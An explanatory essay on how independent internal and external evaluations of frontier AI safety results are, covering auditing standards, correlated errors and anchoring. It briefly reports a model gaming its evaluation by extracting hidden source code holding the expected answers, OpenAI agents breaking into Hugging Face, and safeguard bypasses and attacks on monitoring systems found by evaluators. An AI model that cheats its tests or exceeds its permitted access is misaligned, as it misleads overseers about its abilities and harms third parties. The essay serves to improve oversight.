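# Independence and Bias in Internal and External Evaluation of AI Safety Results

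## How AI safety results are produced and who checks them

Companies that develop advanced AI models test them for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and for misbehaviour such as deceiving users or evading monitoring. Researchers usually give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Developers use the results to help decide whether to release the model and what protections to put in place.

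Most of the people who produce these results work for the developer. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of its model Claude Opus 5 in-house, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), and Kumari describes similar in-house testing at OpenAI and Google DeepMind in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The internal team consists of employees who test the models or review the company's safety claims. An external evaluator is a person or organisation outside the developer that does either. Both groups have to make judgement calls throughout an evaluation, and any of these can introduce bias.

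### One result from start to finish

In 2025 Anthropic ran an experiment on whether its Claude models could help people acquire a biological weapon.

Evaluators can't test for danger in general, so before designing a test they pick a path to some harm and look for the points where a model might help. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls this risk modelling. Much of the judgement is in deciding what to leave out. The Institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area is weak evidence of a low score in another. A team that happens to pick an area where the model is weak will get an accurate, reassuring result that leaves out areas where the model may be more capable.

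Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Of the seven developers it compares, it credits only Anthropic with a trial of this kind. A control group had only basic internet resources, and the other participants had Claude as well. Researchers call the difference in performance "uplift". Nobody can let participants acquire an actual weapon, so the trial uses the written plan as a substitute, and somebody has to judge how good a substitute it is. The size of the uplift also depends on how much the control group already knows, how long they get, and how hard they try, so a more resourceful control group would make the same model look less dangerous.

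The AI Security Institute writes down its tasks, scoring rules and the expected form of its headline claims before it receives a model, a practice known as preregistration. It chooses the final prompts later, because evaluators need access to the model to find good ones.

Evaluators have a good deal of freedom in elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability. They reword their prompts, give the model software tools, train it further on a particular kind of task, or bypass its safeguards. In the bioweapons trial, Anthropic removed Claude's safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. Deciding when to stop is hard because nobody knows the most a model can do, and the Institute concedes that it is a long way from being able to claim its results come close. A team that expects a weak model can therefore stop at a low score without any sign that the model could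 do better. Evaluators can also overestimate a model's ability if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so the Institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate. Elicitation is also limited by the time available. The Institute allows several weeks for its most thorough tests, but Dave Kasten of the research group Palisade Research told NPR, for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

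Anthropic had the consulting firm Deloitte grade the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps of acquisition. An outside grader has less reason to want a particular score. But whoever writes the rubric decides which steps count and how much credit a partly correct answer earns, and the grader follows those decisions. Many evaluations now use an AI grader, a model that scores another model's outputs, and someone then has to check its scores against those of human experts.

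The conclusion evaluators draw from a score depends partly on where they place the burden of proof. Anthropic combined the trial with other evidence, including expert probing of the model and written tests of virology. It concluded in its *System card* (2025) that it could not rule out uplift at the level that calls for "ASL-3" protections, a tier of safeguards in its own safety policy. A team that required positive proof of danger could look at the same scores and report that it had found none.

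The 2026 thresholds leave just as much to judgement. Anthropic's "CB-1" threshold concerns significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic admits that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model crosses it. "CB-2" concerns novel weapons. Anthropic decided that its Mythos 5 model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The later Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated biology and chemistry tests, and slightly better on some. Anthropic nonetheless judged Mythos 5 the stronger model on additional evidence, and concluded that Opus 5 did not cross CB-2 either. That conclusion may well be right, but insofar as it rests on the comparison, a mistake about Mythos 5 would carry over to Opus 5.

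Developers test a model, fix the problems they find and test again before deciding whether to release it, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR. In 2025, Anthropic responded to an unclear result by releasing Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards switched on. This is a sensible approach, but the release decision then depends more on whether the safeguards work well enough to make the remaining risk acceptable.

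Finally, the developer publishes a system card with each new model. On a separate schedule, it publishes a risk report, which sets out its argument and evidence about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic's risk report covers all of its models at once. The developer decides how much of its method to include in these documents. The system card describes the bioweapons trial in two pages, and NPR found that such documents often give little detail on how the developer reached a result. Readers outside the company therefore see the result but only some of the many choices that led to it.

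### What external evaluators do

External evaluation takes several forms. An outsider may test a model, as METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In an external review, the outsider critiques a case that the developer has already written. METR (2026) reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion. In a holistic assessment, the outsider makes its own case about risk, using evidence that it gathers or requests. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) does this for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An embedded assessor works inside the developer for a period, with access to internal systems or staff. METR began doing this at Anthropic in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boise State Public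 Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced such an arrangement with four organisations a month later. An outsider may also investigate an incident, as METR did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

METR appears in every one of these examples, partly because it is prominent and partly because there are few alternatives. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Five pieces of external work on a developer may therefore represent considerably fewer than five separate views.

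The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in a 2025 report on third-party assessments that its members' internal teams typically assess risk in two stages. In the capability assessment, the team works out whether a model has crossed a threshold, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds protections, and the team then does a mitigation assessment to judge whether those protections work and whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead with further training or release.

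Outsiders can contribute to either stage, and the Forum gives them three functions. In confirmation, they check the developer's own work by re-running its tests, examining whether the tests measure the right thing, or following the argument from evidence to conclusion. (The Forum calls this last check "holistic review". It corresponds to an external review, not a holistic assessment, because the outsider starts from the developer's case.) In robustness work, they test the same safety claim with methods they choose, including deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. In supplementation, they provide the internal team with expertise or extra labor.

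Different kinds of outside involvement catch different mistakes. Someone who re-runs a test exactly may discover a coding error or an oddly sensitive prompt, but will reproduce any flaw in the design. A reviewer of the design can spot a method that consistently over- or underestimates the risk, but will miss errors that only appear when the test runs. A reviewer of the written argument sees how the developer intended the safeguards to work, which may differ from how they do work. An outsider who supplies expertise the developer lacks is hardly checking the result, because they are helping to produce it. Yet a developer that hired biologists to help produce its results and one that let biologists challenge its conclusions could both truthfully say that outside experts took part.

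The Forum also holds that third-party assessments can "complement – but do not replace" internal processes, and it leaves their timing and depth to the developer. This is the view of the companies being assessed. It is a fair description of current practice but a much weaker argument for what practice should be.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

People have been confused about what outsiders had checked since the beginning of the field. In March 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, reported on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, the earliest entry in the list of evaluations in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Some people thought METR had audited the two models or was overseeing the companies on the public's behalf. METR rejected that description and regarded the work as an informal pilot of what an audit might involve. It had worked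 under a confidentiality agreement, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody had formally committed to considering its findings when deciding on release. OpenAI also had not let the testers fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) or given them the version it eventually released.

The tests therefore supported a limited statement about how certain versions of a model behaved under certain conditions. An audit of the company would have to cover much that no test of a model can measure. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. For example, it matters whether the company monitors every place where the model runs and how staff respond when they see something worrying. Apollo, an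 external evaluator, was moving into embedded work at the time and so had a stake in this conclusion, but the distinction is sound regardless. A model could pass every test shortly before release after months of poorly supervised use inside the company.

METR's more recent Frontier Risk Report assessed developers rather than single models, and drew on non-public information about how they use and monitor AI internally. But METR cautions that the exercise was not designed to provide robust accountability, and it gave a similar warning about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The government-backed AI Security Institute considers the science too young for outside evaluators to certify a system as safe.

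### Bias and noise

Evaluations are subject to two kinds of error, bias and noise, and a second evaluator helps with them to very different degrees. Bias is error in a consistent direction, so it remains when the evaluator repeats the work in the same way. Noise is random variation, which arises because models give different answers to the same question on different occasions and because any set of test tasks is a small sample of those evaluators might have chosen.

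METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon" depended heavily on how it scored cheating. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

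The range from 5 to 40 hours reflects noise, and more tasks of the same kind would narrow it. The gap between 11 and 270 hours comes from a decision about scoring, so more testing under either rule would not close it. The gap does not prove that one particular rule is biased, since that would require knowing the true value. But two evaluators who share a rule will tend to agree with each other whether or not the rule is good.

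METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it. This conclusion is plausible, but if OpenAI's internal team reached it from the same scores, the agreement between them would be weaker evidence than it appears.

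A second evaluator's agreement provides less evidence when it depends on the first evaluator's work. Suppose that a model is as likely to be safe as dangerous, and that an evaluator gives the right verdict 80% of the time in either case. If the evaluator declares the model safe, the probability that it is safe rises from 50% to 80%. If a second evaluator, equally accurate and with independent errors, also declares it safe, the probability rises to about 94%. If the second evaluator simply adopts the first verdict, the probability stays at 80%, no matter how many others do the same. Most real evaluators fall between these two cases, because they have seen some of the developer's results, used some of its data or depended on its goodwill.

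## What it means for an evaluator to be independent

"Independent" often just means "from outside the company". *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, uses "independent evaluations" as shorthand for evaluations by external third parties. Others use the word more narrowly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says outsiders can add "methodological independence". The UK AI Security Institute emphasises freedom from conflicts of interest, including when choosing which risks to test. A consultant who re-runs a developer's test unchanged comes from outside the company but has not chosen the risk or brought a new method.

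### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditors have faced this problem for much longer, because the companies they audit pay them. The international code of ethics for accountants distinguishes two kinds of independence. Independence of mind, also called independence in fact, means that nothing compromises the auditor's professional judgement. Independence in appearance means that there are no circumstances that would probably lead a reasonable and informed outsider to conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had suffered.

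An evaluator can be independent in fact but not in appearance, or the reverse. One who owns shares in a developer may still judge its model fairly, though outsiders would have good reason to doubt it. One with no ties may defer to the developer because it has a good reputation, or because its risk report was the first thing the evaluator read. Nobody can inspect an evaluator's state of mind, so most rules restrict ties or require evaluators to disclose them. This is reasonable, but a disclosure form that lists no ties is only weak evidence of independence in fact, because it would not reveal, for example, that the evaluator had anchored on the developer's report.

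The test of appearance also requires an informed outsider, and in AI there often isn't one. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that developers and evaluators generally negotiate each contract separately and keep its terms confidential. Sometimes the public doesn't even learn who the evaluator was.

### Degrees of independence

Engineering standards treat independence as a matter of degree. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software and other systems, distinguishes three kinds. Evaluators have technical independence if they took no part in building the system and form their own understanding of the problem, preferably with their own tools. They have managerial independence if they answer to a different organisation from the builders, decide for themselves what to examine and how, and can report their findings without the builders' approval. They have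 financial independence if somebody outside the development organisation controls their budget, so the builders can't end an unwelcome investigation by cutting its funding.

External evaluators of AI usually have more technical independence than either of the other two kinds. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), developers largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. An evaluator may therefore have excellent methods of its own but little say over what it can use them to assess.

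IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems such as those that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency, sets three grades of independence for the people who assess whether a system is safe. An independent person has no direct responsibility for the work under assessment. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work. An independent organisation has separate management and other resources. An independent person is enough for the least critical safety functions, while the most critical need an independent organisation. In between, the standard favours the higher grade where the design is complex, the technology is new or the company has little experience with anything similar. All three conditions apply to advanced AI, so by the same logic its assessors should be near the top of this scale.

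An internal team can have some independence on this scale. An employee who tests a model but did not help train it resembles an independent person, and a safety team that reports separately from the product teams resembles an independent department. IEC 61508 allows a company's own assessors to count as an independent organisation if their management and resources are separate enough. This separation would be hard to achieve in an AI company whose finances depend heavily on a few models, since a failed release would hurt both the safety team and the product team.

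Brundage and colleagues accept that internal auditors can have some operational independence from product teams, but consider them "insufficiently independent to provide credible assurance" on their own. They disagree with the engineers less than it seems. An engineer wants an evaluator to find faults, and a separate department may be perfectly good at that. Brundage and colleagues want a verdict that a sceptical customer or government could rely on, so it also matters to them whether the evaluator appears independent.

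### What AI evaluators are supposed to do

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that outside auditors verify developers' safety and security claims using non-public information, and judge the developers' practices against relevant standards. Many of its rules for them come from financial auditing. These rules bar auditors from having a direct financial stake in the developer, relying heavily on a single client, or mixing audits with consulting, and they require a waiting period for people who move between developer and auditor.

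Other rules concern control of the work. Auditors themselves should choose the metrics, decide how to draw out the behaviour they are looking for, and define success and failure. They should be free to widen the investigation if they find something unexpected. The developer can correct factual errors in a draft and respond to its conclusions, but the auditor should document those responses. If the developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable inference. Without this rule, a developer with something to hide would do better by refusing access than by granting it.

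AEF-1, a 2025 standard recommended by the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. Brundage and colleagues describe it as ruling out payment that depends on the result, requiring evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, and protecting their freedom to choose methods. Disclosure helps readers judge independence in appearance but does not remove the conflict.

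AEF-1 and *Frontier AI Auditing* agree on a lot, but nearly half of the 26 people who wrote AEF-1 also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Some contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which could gain business if audits became standard. The recommendations may be right, but the agreement supports them less than agreement between two separate groups would.

Legislators have also started to write independence into law. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. California has created an official designation for verification organisations that can demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods", but does not require developers to use them. In many of the bills, legislators acknowledge that standards for judging the evaluators are lacking.

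Embedded assessors are a difficult case for all of these rules. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose that developers give these assessors access similar to that of employees doing the same sort of work. The developer could redact sensitive information from the assessors' reports, but to protect their independence, the assessors would keep editorial control and say whether a redaction affected the conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluation on the developer's terms will become normal. Charnock and colleagues point out that on-site inspection is common in nuclear power, banking and meat production. But inspectors in those industries typically have a legal right to be there, whereas an AI company invites its embedded assessors and, unless the contract prevents it, can decline to invite them back.

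### The four AI Assurance Levels

An evaluation can be independent without being thorough. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, favourable or not. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

AAL-1, or limited assurance, usually involves a few weeks to a few months of work on one system. The auditors query several versions of the model, with safety filters on and off, and run their own tests for dangerous capabilities. They also read some internal documents and interview key staff. These audits can reveal capabilities that show up under standard tests, and glaring gaps between policies and documentation. They can miss capabilities that take sophisticated elicitation to find, and they can't rule out concealment by the developer, because the auditors largely believe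 what it tells them. Brundage and colleagues cite METR's review of an Anthropic risk report from summer 2025 as an example. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, at a very rough cost of $300,000 to $600,000.

An AAL-2 audit (moderate assurance) takes months and also covers the company's practices. Auditors repeat a sample of the internal tests, interview staff across several functions, and compare written policy with what people do. They also check that the model they examined is the one in use. They can detect negligence and cherry-picked results, but only in the areas they sample, and they still assume the company is not actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-2 a near-term goal for the leading developers and put the cost at $1 million or more.

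At AAL-3, or high assurance, several auditors stay for years and can examine any system or decision, including the inner workings of the models. They watch major training runs and review release decisions as the developer makes them. Someone other than the developer has to pay the auditors. These arrangements should expose most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs. The auditors still have to assume that their monitoring works and that at least one of them is honest and competent.

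AAL-4 (very high assurance) should hold up even if the company is trying to cheat. It would require tamper-evident records, checks on the computer hardware, unannounced inspections, and several audit teams with "no shared dependencies". It is meant for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. Even at this level, a completely new method of evasion could succeed. In January 2026 the paper called AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, and expressed hope that heavy investment might make them possible in early and late 2027 respectively.

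The levels are useful mainly because they make auditors state their assumptions. Their detection rates haven't been measured, so nobody knows how many more faults an AAL-2 audit would find than an AAL-1 audit. They also combine time, access and independence in a single number. For example, Charnock and colleagues recount that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The duration suggests AAL-1, but the access went well beyond querying a model from outside.

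### When evaluators make the same mistakes

AAL-4 requires teams without shared dependencies because a second evaluator helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one missed. Suppose that each of two evaluators misses a given fault with probability p, and that their misses have correlation r. A correlation of 0 means that one evaluator's miss tells you nothing about the other's, and 1 means that they always miss the same faults. The probability that both miss the fault is

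p² + r·p(1 − p).

The first term is the probability that both evaluators miss a fault if their errors are independent. The second is the extra probability that comes from making the same mistakes. If each evaluator misses 30% of faults, both miss 9% when r is 0 and 19.5% when r is 0.5. When r is 1, both miss the same 30%, so the second evaluator catches no faults that the first missed.

In the middle case, the second evaluator has a 65% chance of missing a fault that the first has missed. An evaluator who missed 65% of all faults, independently of the first, would be an equally useful second check. A less capable evaluator with a different approach can therefore be more useful than a better one who works the same way as the first.

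Shared tests are a common source of correlation. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the company gives them guidance on getting the best performance from its models. This is useful because GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the software around it condensed earlier work to preserve the relevant context, so an evaluator who left this feature out would underestimate the model. But if the guidance omits some other technique, everyone who relies on it may make the same underestimate.

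Suppose the guidance lowers each evaluator's miss rate from 30% to 20% but raises the correlation from 0 to 0.5. The chance that both miss a fault then rises from 9% to 12%, even though each evaluator has improved. These numbers are only illustrative, and the guidance would be worth having if the correlation rose less. OpenAI also describes Codex as a floor, which leaves evaluators free to try other set-ups. A second evaluation would be more useful if at least one evaluator did so.

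An evaluator can use its own methods and still rely on the developer for part of the test. The AI Security Institute found a single method of bypassing GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked across the malicious hacking requests it tried, which OpenAI had supplied. This was evidence of a weakness in the safeguards, but if the Institute had found no bypass, the result would have revealed little about kinds of misuse that OpenAI had left off the list.

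Shared training and social ties are harder to measure. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay critical of the field, describes AI safety as a social cluster and names Apollo Research, METR and the AI Security Institute as its most notable evaluation organisations. People who read the same papers and move between the same few employers may come to worry about the same failures. Shared concerns don't make any of them wrong, and some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field. Brundage and colleagues want a larger and more varied pool of auditors partly for this reason.

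Evaluators with no connection to each other can still be misled by the same assumption. For example, an internal team and an outside evaluator may both treat a developer's main public model as representative of the company, when a less restricted version used by its staff poses the greater risk. Both could report correct results and still miss the danger. Kalkar and colleagues similarly criticise current plans for verification organisations for concentrating on catastrophic risks from the models themselves and giving less attention to how people use them.

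Evaluators may also see each other's results, and a reviewer who knows that an earlier search found nothing may search less carefully. A developer's access to an evaluator's information can cause problems too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that it is difficult to fully trust an evaluator's independence or results if the evaluator lacks privacy. A developer that saw the external evaluator's questions could train its model to pass them, and the model would then pass both the internal and external tests.

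Some correlation would remain even if evaluators shared nothing, because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose half of all faults are easy, and each evaluator misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard, and each misses 50%. Each evaluator still misses 30% overall. But both miss the same 13% of faults, rather than the 9% given by the simple calculation, even though neither has influenced the other. Estimating r is also difficult, because faults that everyone missed do not appear in the record until something goes wrong.

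### Independence, competence, access and impartiality

An evaluator can be independent and still do a poor job for lack of competence, access or impartiality. Competence is the ability to carry out and interpret the tests, access is what the evaluator can see and use, and impartiality is having no preference for one answer.

A well-informed internal team with the power to block a release probably has better access than any outsider and may have more expertise. Its power to block gives its findings consequences, which many external evaluations lack, but that authority doesn't make the team independent. It may even attract more pressure, because the team can stop a launch that its colleagues want. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. To judge how independent such a team is, one would want to know who sets its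 budget, who can overrule it, and what happened to the careers of the people who last said no. If the answers are good, the team could have considerable independence in fact, though it would still lack independence in appearance.

An unpaid outsider with only public access doesn't depend on the developer for a salary or for approval of the report, but can't see unreleased models or internal safeguards. The outsider has to rely on what the developer has published and can repeat its errors. Being unpaid also doesn't remove every source of pressure. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) observes that researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats. An outsider can still give strong evidence that a public model is unsafe, since one reproducible failure may be enough, but failing to find a problem is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

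A rival AI company has the expertise and equipment to test a model well, and the developer doesn't control its budget or staff. It also has its own tests, although engineers who trained at similar companies may share many blind spots. But it isn't impartial. If a rival would gain from the developer's embarrassment, its praise deserves more weight than its criticism. Companies that test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, might instead be lenient, because each hopes for the same treatment and a bad result could lead to stricter regulation of the whole industry. In that case, readers should discount the praise. They need to know which incentive is stronger to decide whether to discount the praise or the criticism.

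## How knowing an earlier result shifts a later judgement

External evaluators often read a developer's conclusion before reaching their own, and may then end up closer to it than the evidence justifies. Psychologists call this anchoring. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described how people who estimate by adjusting an initial value typically adjust it too little. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* that the initial value may be unrelated to the question or may come from the person's own unfinished calculation, and they cite evidence of anchoring in legal judgements, forecasts, negotiations and purchases. One explanation is that people save effort by keeping their starting figure and adjusting it only roughly for new information.

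*Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a number from a wheel of fortune, which pulls people's estimates towards it even though it is obviously irrelevant. Any movement towards such a number is a mistake. But a developer's finding about its own model is some evidence, so an evaluator whose judgement moves towards it may be anchoring or may be learning from people who know the model well.

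### How far an evaluator should move

Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, in *Social Influence among Experts*, work out how much weight a person should give to somebody else's estimate of the same quantity. Suppose that your estimate has error variance A (the average squared error) and the other person's has error variance B. Let C be the covariance of the two errors, which is high when you tend to make the same mistakes. The combination with the smallest error variance gives the other person's estimate a weight of

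(A − C) / (A + B − 2C).

An evaluator who finds that an equally accurate team got a different answer should give that answer a weight of one half, whatever the covariance of their errors. If the errors are independent and the evaluator's variance is three times the other team's, the right weight is three quarters. An outsider who had two weeks with a model may be right to defer heavily to an internal team that had months.

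The formula assumes that neither estimate is consistently too high or too low. If the developer's team has a reason to prefer a low figure, the outside evaluator should correct for that first or move less. In practice nobody knows A, B or C for an AI safety result, so it's hard to tell from the size of a move alone whether the evaluator has anchored. Moving most of the way to the developer's figure could be justified, and even a small move could be too large if that figure was worthless.

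### How readers count the same evidence twice

Even an evaluator who gives the earlier result the right weight can mislead readers, because the readers usually see the earlier result too.

Suppose an internal team puts the probability of some serious harm at 2%, and an outsider's own evidence points to 12%. The outsider has read the internal report and gives its figure a weight of 0.6, and so reports 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 12% = 6%. Readers see estimates of 2% and 6% and conclude that the two parties differ by 4 percentage points, although their evidence differs by 10. A reader who averages the published figures gets 4%, whereas the average of the two separate estimates would have been 7%.

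The reader's average is also less accurate. Call the internal figure I and the outsider's own estimate E, and suppose that they are equally accurate, with independent errors of variance V. The average of the two published figures is

½I + ½(wI + (1 − w)E) = ½(1 + w)I + ½(1 − w)E.

The internal figure gets more than half the weight because it enters twice, once directly and once through the outsider's report. The variance of this average is V(1 + w²)/2, which is 0.5V with no anchoring (w = 0) and 0.68V, or 36% more, with w = 0.6. At w = 1, the outsider just repeats the internal figure, and the variance is V, the same as for a single evaluation.

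The outsider hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. The reported 6% has a variance of V(w² + (1 − w)²), or 0.52V, which is very close to the lowest possible from combining these two estimates. A reader who used the outsider's figure alone would do better than one who averaged it with the internal figure. Even when w = 0.5, which makes the outsider's figure the best possible combination, averaging it with the internal figure raises the variance from 0.5V to 0.625V. It is fair to ask an external evaluator what they now believe or what their own evidence indicated, but readers who want a second opinion need to know what the evaluator's own evidence indicated.

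Readers could undo the double counting if they knew w. In the example, (6% − 0.6 × 2%) / 0.4 gives back the original 12%. But an evaluator who has anchored without noticing can't report w.

Anchoring also makes the two parties look more certain than they are, because people reasonably treat close agreement as a sign of accuracy. Without anchoring, the squared gap between I and E would average 2V over many pairs of estimates. With w = 0.6, the gap shrinks to 40% of its unanchored size and the squared gap to 16%. A reader who judged accuracy from the gap would, on average, put the variance of the mean of the two estimates at 0.08V, less than an eighth of the true 0.68V.

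More of a consistent bias also remains in the average when the outsider has seen the internal result. If the internal team's method puts every risk 5 points too low and the outsider's doesn't, the average of two separate estimates is 2.5 points too low. With w = 0.6, the average of the published figures is 4 points too low.

Evaluators publish verdicts more often than percentages, and they don't give arguments exact weights such as 0.6, but their judgements can shift in the same way. An outsider who would have written "the evidence does not support this conclusion" may instead write "we broadly agree, with reservations" after reading the developer's case first. A board or a regulator then has two documents that seem to support each other, and cannot tell how much of the second came from the first.

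### Reviewers who see other people's verdicts

The experiments on this question come mostly from peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers and funding proposals. Peer review is a reasonable comparison for AI safety evaluation in that both require experts to assess complicated technical work without knowing the right answer.

Teplitskiy and colleagues recruited 277 faculty members at seven US medical schools to review 47 short research proposals. Each reviewer gave a proposal an overall score from 1 to 8. In most cases the reviewer then saw an invented range of scores, such as "2–5", attributed to other reviewers. The researchers randomly set this range above or below the reviewer's own score, except that reviewers who had given very high scores always saw a lower range and those who had given very low scores always saw a higher one. Reviewers changed their scores in 47%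 of these cases, and all but one of the changes went towards the invented scores. Reviewers in the control group could also reconsider but saw no other scores, and they changed none of their 30 reviews.

The reviewers were anonymous to one another, so they had little to gain by fitting in. They presumably changed their scores because they thought the other scores were informative. This was sensible given what they believed, and Teplitskiy called it "generally good to take other opinions into account" in Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’*.

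If anything, the reviewers moved too little. The invented scores were on average 2.75 points from the reviewers' own, and most reviewers who changed their score did so by a single point. The average shift across all the reviews was about half a point, which is a weight of a little under 0.2. By the formula above, the weight should have been at least 0.5 for reviewers who thought the others about as good as themselves. Teplitskiy and colleagues also conclude that the reviewers overvalued their own opinions. One could say they anchored mostly on their own first scores and only slightly on other people's.

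Small shifts can still change decisions. Teplitskiy and colleagues calculate that only two out of six winning proposals would have stayed winners under the revised scores. (They based the real awards on the original scores, so the invented ones did no harm.)

The most highly cited tenth of reviewers changed their scores 24% less often than the rest, and women changed theirs 13% more often than men. Neither difference seems to reflect accuracy, because the initial scores of highly cited reviewers and of women were about as far from their colleagues' average as those of other reviewers. This is only a rough measure of accuracy, since nobody knew the true quality of the proposals. When evaluators share their judgements, their joint conclusion will tend to favour whoever is least willing to change theirs. If a prominent internal team keeps its view and a less established outsider adopts it, their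 agreement will mostly reflect the internal team's view, whichever of them was right at the start.

Evaluators who have found a serious problem may be harder to persuade than those who haven't, which would be good for safety, but the evidence is too weak to rely on in designing an evaluation. Reviewers who had given very low scores raised them only 24% of the time, while those who had given very high scores lowered them 64% of the time. But reviewers with middling scores, for whom the direction was random, were about equally likely to move up or down. The difference could therefore come from how people behave at the extremes of a scale, or from the kind of person who gives extreme scores.

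The reviewers in that experiment had formed an opinion first, whereas Stelmakh and colleagues tested what happens when people learn of an earlier verdict before they start. They asked master's students, PhD students and recent graduates, mostly from five leading US universities, to review a machine learning paper as if for a major conference. Those who did well would be invited to review for the conference itself. A random half received a copy with an extra line in a checklist on the first page, saying that another major conference had rejected the paper. The experiment produced 133 usable reviews of 19 papers, 65 of them by people who had seen the extra line.

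Those who knew of the rejection gave overall scores 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 1.30 points lower. If the line had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance in about 4% of such experiments. At a competitive conference, an effect of this size could matter. Stelmakh and colleagues point to figures from one held in 2012, where papers with an average score of 2.67 out of 4 were six times as likely to get in as papers with 2.33, a difference of one point from one of three reviewers. (The higher-scoring papers may also have been better, so the score alone didn't necessarily cause this.)

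The overall scores don't show whether the students were anchored or correctly inferred that a rejected paper is probably worse. A rejection is weak evidence of low quality, since reviewers of the same paper often disagree. Stelmakh and colleagues deliberately take no position on whether the effect is undesirable. The scores for each criterion are more informative. Students who knew about the rejection scored the papers 0.44 points lower for clarity on a five-point scale, about the same drop as for quality (0.46) and a larger one than for significance (0.36). Quality and significance are hard to judge, so another conference's opinion might help, but a reader can tell how clear a paper is by reading it, and a past rejection should add very little. The simplest explanation is that the students who knew about the rejection read the same pages less charitably, which is closer to confirmation bias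 than to a considered use of evidence. However, the differences between the criteria are small, and the experiment wasn't designed to compare them.

The students who saw the notice reported the same confidence in their reviews as those who didn't. This may not mean much, because the students were hoping for an invitation and nearly all of them chose one of two safe-looking answers, at the middle of the scale or just above it. Still, the finding gives no reason to think that an evaluator's confidence will show whether an earlier result has affected them.

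### Auditors and raters

Earley, Hoffman and Joe (2008), in *Reducing Management's Influence on Auditors' Judgments*, studied a situation much more like external review of a risk report. American auditors had to assess companies' internal controls, the procedures meant to keep accounts accurate. Each company's managers first looked for weaknesses and classified them by severity, and the auditors then made their own assessment. The study found that knowing management's classification influenced the auditors' judgements.

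The researchers designed the experiment to test whether auditors used management's rating on purpose or couldn't help being influenced by it, and concluded that the influence was unintentional. Psychologists call this inability to set aside what one already knows "the curse of knowledge". The influence was smaller when auditors had to assess and write down how likely each weakness was to affect the accounts, and by how much, which suggests that the rating had been replacing analysis the auditors would otherwise have done.

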